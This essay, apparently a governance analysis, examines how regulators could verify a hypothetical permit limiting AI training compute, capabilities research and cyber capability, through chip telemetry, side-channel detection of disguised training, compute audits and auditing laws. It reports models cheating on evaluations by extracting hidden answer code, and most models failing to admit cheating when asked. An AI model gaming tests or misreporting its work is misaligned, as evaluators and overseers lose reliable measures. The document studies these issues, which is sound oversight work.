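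Even simple monitoring needs some protection of this kind. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) draws on O'Gara et al. (2025), among others, to list what a chip must guarantee before a regulator can rely on its readings. The owner must be unable to change the readings at the source, the chip must sign them before sending them, and the monitoring software must start securely. Rahman and Tajdari end by asking whether anyone can build hardware that meets these requirements.

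### Links too slow for a large training run

The regulator could also make large training runs impractical on most of the fleet by limiting the speed of the links between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights. For a model with one trillion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is about 2 terabytes. A link that carries one megabyte a second would need 23 days for that exchange, but it could carry about 250,000 tokens of the model's text output every second, at roughly four bytes each.

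Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. In a year, 128 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.3% of the invented permit's ceiling. The regulator would therefore know that such a group could not train a model at the ceiling, even without knowing what the group was doing. Inspectors would need to check the cables and keep the site under observation, but would not need to see any code.

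If the hypothetical permit required slow links for 400,000 of the 500,000 chips, the regulator could concentrate on the other 100,000 to enforce the FLOP ceiling. A 1% gap in the records for those 100,000 chips would amount to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, a fifth of what a 1% gap would be for the whole fleet.

Slow links are only a partial barrier. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, which Scher and Thiergart count among the core difficulties of verification. Chips behind slow links could also run small experiments or generate text to train another model. The links would therefore help with condition (a) but do little for condition (b), which covers experiments of every size. With slow links, the developer also could no longer switch chips from serving customers to training whenever demand was low.

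### What exists and what is still on paper

| Check | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Inspections and security cameras | A history of the chips already sold |
| Metering power | Ordinary electricity meters | A reliable way to work out the computing from the power |
| Replay | Limited experiments | A cluster that both sides trust, and a method for reinforcement learning |
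| Certificates from chips | Confidential computing on some chips, and limited open-source certificates | Chips that resist a determined owner |
| FlexHEG | Designs | A finished device that security experts have tried to break |
| Slow links | Suitable network technology | Minor changes to the equipment, and permanent monitoring of the sites |

Proposals that depend on the chips' own security are the least ready. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and that someone who controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. Other researchers have broken the H100's confidential computing at low cost. Nvidia says this feature is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks, but a developer that owns its chips would have the physical access needed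 to carry them out.

Confidential computing is already useful where both sides want it to work. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Relying on it is riskier when the owner wants to cheat. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Owners usually cannot repair flaws in the hardware itself, so they may have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

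Devices that record the traffic between chips would avoid some of these problems but have others. Baker and colleagues calculate that one such device could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to store a sample or analyse the data immediately. It would also be very hard to attach to the fastest connections between chips, which are proprietary. Methods that read simpler physical signals therefore look more promising for the next few years, and three groups of researchers tested some in 2026.

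### Telling training from other work by its physical signals

Training leaves a physical trace because it involves more work than inference. When a model answers a question, data passes through it once. In training, the chips also calculate how each weight should change and then update the weights. That calculation takes about twice as much computing as the first pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

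Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Collecting them once a second does not noticeably slow the chip, and they contain no information about the content of the weights or data. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a program to classify whether a chip was training a model, based on 30 seconds of readings at a time. It was right in 98.2% of cases. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else as training.

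In a separate test on one chip type, 101 of 286 non-training setups used computing and memory in the same proportions as training, so distinguishing them from training required the pattern of use over time, not just a single snapshot.

Nearly half of the training runs were deliberate attempts at disguise. On kinds of disguise absent from its training data, the program was right 92.2% of the time on average and 42.6% in the worst case, which involved attackers who knew how an earlier version worked. After training on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A regulator would thus have to keep its methods secret and update them often, since a developer would be unlikely to supply examples of its newest disguise.

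The study has two limits that matter for a permit. First, no run used more than eight chips, whereas a frontier developer may use tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be harder to hide because of the heavy traffic between chips. This is plausible, and they detected at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several chips, but they did not test a large cluster. Second, they assumed that nobody had tampered with the readings. A cloud company that monitors its customers can come close to ensuring this today, but the holder of the hypothetical permit owns its chips and so may be able to alter the readings.

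### What 98.2% means across 100,000 jobs

Even with an accuracy of 98.2%, most of the jobs the program flags would be false alarms if hidden training is rare. Suppose the developer declares 100,000 jobs as inference and 100 of them are really training. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, the program would catch 99 of those and wrongly flag 3,057 (3.06%) of the 99,900 genuine inference jobs. Only about one in 32 of the 3,156 jobs on the regulator's list would be hidden training.

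This treats each job as a single 30-second decision, because the published rates apply to 30-second windows and not to whole jobs. An hour-long job has 120 windows, and the result depends heavily on how the regulator combines them. If errors were independent, a regulator that flagged every job with at least one alarm would flag 98% of honest hour-long jobs, while one that required alarms in more than half of the windows would flag almost none. But the errors are probably not independent. An unusual kind of inference that looks like training in one window will tend to look like training in the next, and a majority vote would not correct that.

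The regulator could replay a short piece of each flagged job. At ten chip-hours per job, 3,156 replays would use about 32,000 chip-hours, which is trivial for a fleet of this size. Getting the data could be harder, since many of the jobs would contain customers' private questions.

The same error rate is too high for compute accounting. If 80% of the hypothetical fleet's time, or 288 million chip-hours a month, goes to inference and other work, the program would wrongly label about 8.8 million chip-hours as training, more than twice the 1% gap of 3.6 million. Physical signals can therefore help the regulator decide where to look, but they are not accurate enough to reconcile the compute records.

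### Readings that the developer does not control

The regulator could get round the problem of forged readings by bringing its own instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy in tests on language models that were new to it. The moment the weights change was especially easy to recognise. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers kept one reading in 256, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

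Another 680 recordings were of training disguised in four different ways. The program was tested on each disguise after learning from the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, and an extra rule designed for that disguise raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer that used them would need more hidden chip time for the same result.

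Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that disguise is substantially harder with their faster readings than with the chips' own, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The telemetry study's average on unfamiliar disguises is 92.2%, not the 98.2% they give, which is its overall accuracy. More importantly, the two studies used different attackers, and those behind the telemetry study's worst result had inside knowledge. Every training recording on the H200 also included at least one complete update of the weights, which a five-second sample from a real data centre might miss. The result is still encouraging for an instrument that does not depend on the developer's software, but the instrument now needs to be tested on more than one chip.

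Monfared and colleagues assumed that the regulator could trust neither the chip nor the computer it sits in. The regulator sends the chip a task and measures how long the answer takes. Three of their four tests use calculations that slow down when the chip is busy with something else. These calculations use considerable power, and running them all the time leaves less capacity for real work.

In the fourth test, the regulator fills a large part of the chip's own memory with random data, 60 gigabytes in the experiment on an H100. At an unpredictable moment, it asks for a calculation that needs this data. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer comes late. In 550 measurements, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect. Monfared and colleagues did not calculate how often any of the four tests would raise a false alarm or miss a violation,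 so their results can't be compared with the 98.2% and 97% from the other studies.

The memory test also cannot distinguish training from inference. It could be more useful for checking the developer's claims about idle chips. In the invented accounts, 25 million chip-hours a month are idle, seven times the 1% gap, and the regulator has no workload to replay for those hours. A chip with most of its memory full of the regulator's data has little room for a large model, and if the chip really is idle, the test would barely interfere with the developer's work.

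## Auditing what the compute was used for

A regulator could account for every chip-hour in a developer's fleet and still not know whether the developer kept to condition (b) of the invented permit, the 20% limit on capabilities R&D. Power readings may show that a job was training, and a replay can confirm that the declared code and data produced the declared model, but neither shows what the training was for. Current probes would give much the same readings for a run that trains a model to write better code and a run that trains it to refuse requests for malware.

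Someone therefore has to read the records and judge the purpose of the work. The fullest proposal is the verified compute allocation disclosure, which Lifland put forward in November 2026. A company would regularly report how it divides its computing among uses such as AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors would check the report. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see did what the company says, and that the company isn't using hidden chips. Compute accounting deals with the hidden chips. Larsen and Dean set out a four-step procedure for the visible ones: log, classify, disclose and verify.

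### Logging every workload

The company would start by building a database of all the compute it uses. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip, when the work ran, and other details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| R&D | The owner, the code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job (if one did), and any jobs or agents the job started |
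| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the amount of text, the transcript unless it is private, and whether the text feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The account, the model, the amount of text, the transcript unless it is private, whether the text feeds into training, and any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the amount of text, the transcript unless the input is private, and the workload being monitored |

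The links between entries are especially useful when AI agents do the research. In the earlier example, the permit holder let a model start training runs without a person's approval. If the model started one in March, the log would list the run under R&D and the model's own session under internal inference, with each entry linked to the other. An auditor who found only one of them would know that something was missing.

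It is not entirely clear what "all the compute it uses" covers. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers and share the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether the chips used for this belong in the developer's total. If cloud partners used 100 million chip-hours a month to serve the invented developer's models, on top of the 360 million from its own fleet, counting them would raise its R&D allowance from 72 million to 92 million chip-hours without any change in its research. The permit should probably leave these chips out of the total, but still count any research that the partners do for the developer.

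### Sorting the work into categories

The company would then convert its chip-hours to a common chip type and sort the workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities work, partly with AI and partly by hand. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. The company would also estimate how much of its compute sat idle.

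Their example company, before any slowdown, divides its compute as follows. The last column applies the same split to the invented fleet.

| Category | Share | Chip-hours in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 230.4 million |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 7.2 million |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 68.4 million |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 14.4 million |
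| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 14.4 million |
| Idle | 7% | 25.2 million |

The first two rows add up to the company's 66% for capabilities. If the invented developer split its compute the same way, it would use 237.6 million chip-hours on capabilities, more than three times its allowance.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took $2.38 billion of this, or at most 27%, and the outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion, about 66%, went to training, research and internal use. The match with Larsen and Dean's 66% is partly a coincidence, because the filing's figures are in dollars instead of chip-hours, and its research costs include safety work and the staff's everyday use of Claude, Anthropic's model. Still, the figures suggest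 that the example is realistic, and that a 20% limit would force a very large change on a company like Anthropic.

### Work that is both safety and capabilities research

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, had already tried to solve the classification problem in August. Its *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that regulators will find it very hard to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because the company knows far more about its own work than they do and most research will probably be a mixture of the two.

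For example, in a project announced in November, OpenAI has invited Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, to examine its models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the work is for debugging and alignment (making models do what they should). Goodfire is an outside safety assessor, but debugging a training run may also produce a better model, so Larsen and Dean's definition might put the compute used for it under capabilities. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably raises the same problem, since it makes the model both safer and more useful.

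Suppose a permit limits capabilities research to 72 million chip-hours a month, and the developer logs 55 million of plain capabilities research and 30 million of mixed work. If the mixed work counts in full, the total is 85 million and the developer has exceeded the limit, but if none of it counts, the developer is well within it. Both sides could therefore agree on every entry in the log and still disagree about whether the developer violated the permit.

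Larsen and Dean would count it in full. They admit they have no crisp definition, but think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use its non-capabilities compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities. A broad definition makes cheating harder, but it also means that safety research with any useful side effect has to compete with commercial research for the same 72 million chip-hours, and a company in a race may well cut the safety work first.

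AI Futures Project instead proposes requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost while its competitors got the benefit. The auditor could check that the work had been published, which is much easier than judging its purpose. But researchers might keep the company's best models and code out of their experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the safety work less relevant. The minimum would therefore start at perhaps 5% and rise to something like 25% only if the results were good, and researchers could ask the auditors for more secrecy case by case.

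Under the alternative in the same proposal, the research stays private and auditors estimate how much the company gains from it. To model the effect of its policies, the AI Futures Project assumes that devoting 25% of compute to safety research advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly. At that one-fifth rate, the 30 million chip-hours of mixed work would count as 6 million, for a total of 61 million. But the actual rate would vary enormously between projects, and a regulator that set it for each one would have to make the judgements that publication was supposed to avoid.

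### Customers whose data the developer does not keep

Some business customers have contracts that forbid the developer from keeping their questions or the model's answers, an arrangement called zero data retention. For this traffic, Larsen and Dean's log records the account, the model and the amount of text, but no transcript, so the auditor can see that an account used a model but not what the model did.

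An outside account could be doing AI research for the developer. Lifland says auditors have to check that models used externally aren't doing research whose results go back to the company.

The missing-data rule used in factory permits would be too harsh here. Suppose the hypothetical developer uses 180 million chip-hours a month to serve customers, and 30% of that (54 million) is private. If the regulator counted all the private use as capabilities R&D, only 18 million chip-hours of the allowance would remain for research. The developer would have to stop offering privacy to customers such as hospitals and banks, which have good reasons to want it.

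It would be better to restrict what the developer can get back from private traffic. AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from serving customers. Larsen and Dean's later, more lenient version lets a company train on customer traffic but counts that traffic as capabilities work. Either rule makes private traffic less worrying because the text cannot quietly become training data. However, an outside partner could still send back an idea or finished software. An auditor could reduce that risk by confirming that each of the largest private accounts belongs to a real customer that pays a normal price and has no research contract with the developer.

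### Publishing the result

For example, Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish a disclosure every two weeks. It would report how the company split its compute between capabilities and other work, explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 of the company's non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute each used.

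The random sample is a useful check that takes little effort. If a tenth of the compute filed as non-capabilities work was really capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time, by the same formula as for replays. If the true figure was only a hundredth, a single sample would include one just 26% of the time, but 26 samples over a year would almost certainly include at least one. These figures assume that readers could recognise such a project from its description, which the company writes.

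Publishing compute figures would not be enough to verify them. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury) examined 61 claims that 12 AI developers had made in public documents. Only 21% of them, about 13, could be verified directly from the information released alongside them. Compute figures would probably be no easier to verify without an auditor, since nobody outside the company can see its log.

The disclosure also needs some legal force. Larsen and Dean would first put it in the safety framework that companies publish under California's S.B. 53, then move it as soon as possible to documents that carry real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect this to work partly through fear, because a chief executive who has to answer for the figures will order internal checks to make sure they are right. Anthropic's filing shows that a developer can report at least a rough split to investors.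 But Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI will not go public this year, so a rule tied to stock market filings would not cover it for now.

### What an error of 6% would mean

Larsen and Dean don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. If research is capped, every chip-hour a company can move into another category gives it an advantage over its rivals. They identify seven points where the figures could go wrong. Two of the most worrying are research on compute outside the company and capabilities work reported under another category. Neither requires an outright lie, since a team short of compute will naturally describe borderline work in the way that suits it. Larsen and Dean would have companies state explicitly that they do neither. Some risks would remain, including executives who lie and employees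 who hide work from their leadership.

They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under this pressure. They do not say in their summary of the argument what the 6% is a share of. The figure is an estimate of what their method could achieve, and nobody appears to have tested the method on a company's real logs or against staff trying to beat it.

Under the invented permit, the size of the possible error depends heavily on what the figure is a share of. If it is a share of all chip-hours, the error could be 21.6 million chip-hours a month. Over twelve months that is 259 million chip-hours, enough for about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or three-quarters of the permit's FLOP ceiling. That would take the developer's unreleased model from 3.6 × 10^26 to 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the figure is a share of the reported capabilities R&D, the error is at most about 4.3 million chip-hours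 a month, or 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP a year. If it is a share of the entries in the log, it is a very poor guide to the error in compute, because a single wrong entry could record a huge training run.

On the first reading, the method could still be good enough for a slowdown. A company that reported 20% for capabilities R&D might be using 26%, which is far below the 66% in the example. But the method could not strictly enforce condition (b). To be sure that the true share was no more than 20%, the regulator would have to require a reported share of at most 14%, and an honest developer would lose 21.6 million chip-hours of research every month. The method could not enforce condition (a) by itself either, because 6% of a fleet this size is enough for a very large model.

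### Auditors under the White House Accord

Larsen and Dean's fourth step is verification by a third party, which raises the question of who would do it. The White House Accord of 29 September is the broadest commitment to outside auditing so far. It describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports.

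As the National Law Review explains, the Accord has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. It does not say who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone has to publish the results. Companies can therefore choose their own auditors and decide what those auditors examine. The Accord covers whether a company's controls work as intended, not how the company divides its compute, so a developer could comply with all four layers without telling an auditor how many chip-hours it spent on capabilities R&D.

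The Accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. If Congress did so, it could add a compute audit without creating a new kind of institution, because the external auditor and the board committee would already exist.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but for an outside organisation. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier company to host a team of them with employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted them to check whether a company follows the training, deployment and safety practices it claims to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

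The AI Futures Project wants auditors to act like privileged employees, and thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify how compute was divided among uses if the penalties for lying were harsh. An auditor who can read the compute log, inspect the code behind an entry and ask the code's owner what it was for has a good chance of spotting a mislabeled training run.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of alignment after post-training. As ITPro describes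 these tasks, none includes checking how OpenAI divides its compute. METR might be able to confirm the size and purpose of one very large run, but the rest of OpenAI's compute would remain unexamined.

Several safety researchers say the access is also narrower than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the evaluations, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

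OpenAI deserves some credit for going further than any law required, but Von Arx's criticism is serious, especially for a compute audit. A complete log can still be misleading about a project, and someone who worked on the project is most likely to point this out. That person is unlikely to come forward if the company will know about the conversation beforehand.

Anthropic now wants to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei's outline for a law, published on 30 November, includes them along with independent safety tests and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Checking compliance with that wait would require something like Larsen and Dean's log, because an auditor would have to know which model did each piece of internal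 work and that no other chips were running the new model.

### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

California's S.B. 53 already requires disclosures but very little checking. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the idea behind the law is for the state to trust companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and for public bodies to have the power to verify the companies' claims. Company risk management and disclosure are much further along than public verification, and Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

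Whether S.B. 53 could support Larsen and Dean's scheme depends on how detailed the companies' frameworks must be, which California has not yet settled. An auditor could easily check a promise to publish the compute split every two weeks, but would have nothing to count if a framework only promised to "manage research responsibly".

Ziosi and colleagues say that S.B. 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The Illinois measure is S.B. 315. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists it among the transparency bills Anthropic supported. Amodei argued in June that transparency was no longer enough, and Anthropic proposed requiring the largest developers to hire at least one independent evaluator.

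Two California bills from 2025 addressed who should be trusted to audit AI, which the Accord leaves open, but neither provided a method for auditing compute. S.B. 813, as first introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have helped the developer defend itself in some lawsuits. A.B. 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditor misconduct.

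The federal FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules for auditors, both for its yearly audits of large developers and for the licensed verification organisations that would assess the very largest. The U.S. House bill defines the very largest as developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion developing AI.

| Arrangement | Legal force | What the auditor checks | Who can be the auditor |
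|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None | Whether the company's controls work | Anyone the company chooses |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Private agreements | Particular claims about alignment and safeguards | Four organisations that OpenAI chose |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Bill only | Whether the company follows its own framework | A competent third party with no financial interest in the company |
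| FRONTIER Act, verification organisations | Bill only | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | An organisation with a federal licence |

The bill's requirements for frameworks do not mention how a company splits its compute. If a company included a limit on capabilities R&D in its framework, though, the yearly audit would have to cover it, because the audit checks whether the company kept its own promises. This would be the simplest way to bring Larsen and Dean's proposal under federal law, but companies would have to adopt the limit voluntarily unless the Commerce Department's rules required it.

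### Paying auditors without buying them

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. The National Law Review says the Accord's main weakness is that it does not address auditor independence, though it accepts that an auditor chosen by the company can still do a meaningful review. The FRONTIER Act would allow a company to pay its yearly auditor but forbid either to have a financial interest in the other. Verification organisations would face tougher rules, which would require them to show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources.

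The bill would also require the Commerce Department to revoke a verification organisation's licence if models it had verified failed to meet the required standard of safety. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule is clever because an auditor that stays silent about a problem risks losing its licence. Its weakness is that the safety standard depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which people can dispute for years. The rule would work better for a compute audit, where a later investigation could show that a run of 100 million chip-hours was in the wrong category.

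The AI Futures Project's plan for assessing companies' overall risk would average the estimates of several assessors, with the same weights for every company, so a company could gain little by finding one lenient assessor. The regulator could adapt this to compute by having two auditors independently classify the same random sample of log entries. If one put 18% of the fleet's time under capabilities R&D and the other put 25%, the regulator would learn that the developer might be over its limit and that the definition of capabilities R&D was too vague.

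### Keeping the log secret

Larsen and Dean's log would be very valuable to a competitor because it would show which experiments a company was running, on what data and at what scale. The usual remedy is to let the auditor see everything and the public see much less. In Larsen and Dean's scheme, the public gets totals and brief descriptions, while the entries stay inside the company. The FRONTIER Act would likewise require a secure way to submit assessment reports and protect trade secrets, and its rules could set standards for how companies justify redactions.

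Companies can abuse redactions to hide bad news. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted at length in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, has a sensible answer to this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. The rule for interviews is stricter, as Apollo cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

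An auditor could apply the same rules to a compute disclosure. The report might state that the auditor reclassified 3% of the fleet's computing time as capabilities R&D and that the company redacted the reasons. Readers would then know the corrected figure without learning the confidential information behind it.

Fist and colleagues think commercial worries about sharing information on automated AI research are manageable. They argue that the leading companies in the US and China probably know most of the industry-wide technical facts already, and that the public interest in what each company is automating outweighs its commercial interest. They make an exception for some details of new breakthroughs. Their argument seems right for the overall split of compute, much of which Anthropic has now shown to investors in dollars. It is less convincing for descriptions of individual projects, and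 a company might reasonably want to delay sharing some of those by a few months.

### Finding enough people to do it

Few people can read a frontier company's training code and judge what it is for, and most of them work for such companies or did until recently. An episode outline for ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions METR's "monopoly on trust" and "CAISI's $10 million". CAISI is the US government's centre for testing AI, and $10 million is far less than the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in six months.

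The later careers of people who worked on *Trust but Verify* illustrate how small the pool of potential auditors is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI. Such moves are normal, but they make it hard to insist on auditors who are both expert and independent of the industry.

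Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about one kind of risk. A compute audit would need a different mix of people. If one person needed a day to check each of the 30 projects sampled from every two-week disclosure, the checks would take 780 days a year, or between three and four full-time staff per company. Most of the remaining work, such as reconciling chip-hours and confirming customers' accounts, is closer to ordinary financial auditing and does not require a machine learning expert. Programs could do the first round of sorting, as Larsen and Dean propose, but an auditor should not have to rely on the developer's own AI for this.

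The FRONTIER Act would let verification organisations hire subcontractors but require them to report the subcontractors' qualifications. It would also provide for expert panels to advise on the verification organisations' licences. The ChinaTalk outline mentions "jury duty for AI researchers", which would presumably make researchers take turns as evaluators. They would have current knowledge, but they would be inspecting their employers' competitors, so they would need strict confidentiality rules and probably a temporary ban on similar research afterwards.

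## Whether a capability limit can be measured

Condition (c) of the invented permit, the cyber test, is a capability ceiling, meaning a test-based limit on what a model may be able to do. It relates more directly to the harm than a compute limit does, but a capability test has no single correct result. The score depends on details of the test that a permit would have to specify. In 2026, changing some of these details raised the same model's score from mediocre to nearly perfect.

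### What a ceiling has to specify

A complete capability ceiling has five parts:

- a task set, which is the exact problems the model faces;
- a success rule, which says what counts as solving a problem and how often the model may do so;
- a level of elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts and computing that testers use to bring out the most the model can do;
- a testing schedule;
- a tester.

The hardest public example of such a test is Zero Energy, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test whether AI can break into a well-defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the first results on 1 December. Zero Energy simulates a company network with no deliberately planted way in. To succeed, a model must recover the scrambled password of an administrator account on the research systems. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards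 and gave them no hints. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

A smaller token budget would have changed this result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run. If AISI had stopped every run at 70 million, at least half would have failed, and the score would have fallen from 100% to 50% or less.

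How success is defined matters just as much. In April, AISI tested models on an easier network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 would have scored zero under a ceiling that counted only full attacks, but 50% under one that counted steps.

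Even with a clear rule, a few runs are weak evidence of compliance. Suppose condition (c) allows a success rate of at most 20%, and a model's true rate is 30%. The model has a 38% chance of appearing to comply in ten runs, by succeeding no more than twice, but only about a 2% chance in 100 runs. Testing cannot confirm compliance with a ceiling of zero. For example, a model that fails all of 12 runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. Extra runs are at least cheap, since 100 would cost about $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168.

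### Scoring a model that cheats

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of their capability at software work, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. If a model solves nearly all the tasks that take a person ten minutes, half of those that take two hours and almost none that take a day, its horizon is two hours. The model may finish much faster, because the horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people.

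In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
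|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a scale that reads 130 pounds when a person is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots. If horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart indicated, the choice of scoring rule can change the result by about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

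A permit with a ceiling of 24 hours would have allowed GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard rule and banned it under the other two. Even under the standard rule, the result would not have proved compliance, because the interval extends to 40 hours. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable basis for an expert judgement but would be a weak one for enforcing a permit, because part of the evidence came from the company whose compliance was in question.

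METR's standard rule makes sense for measuring honest work, but I would not carry it over to a cyber ceiling. *A model that breaks into the files of the program that scores it has shown some of the very skill the ceiling is meant to limit.*

AISI has met the same problem in cyber tests. It tested five frontier models for cheating, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. Tests for a cyber ceiling should probably count cheating attempts separately and include human review of them.

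The time horizon is also an uneven and imprecise unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human completion times used to calculate horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but an error in the human times as large as the normal difference between people would move each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The stable trend is useful for forecasting, but a regulator enforcing a ceiling needs an accurate horizon for each model.

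### The software around the model

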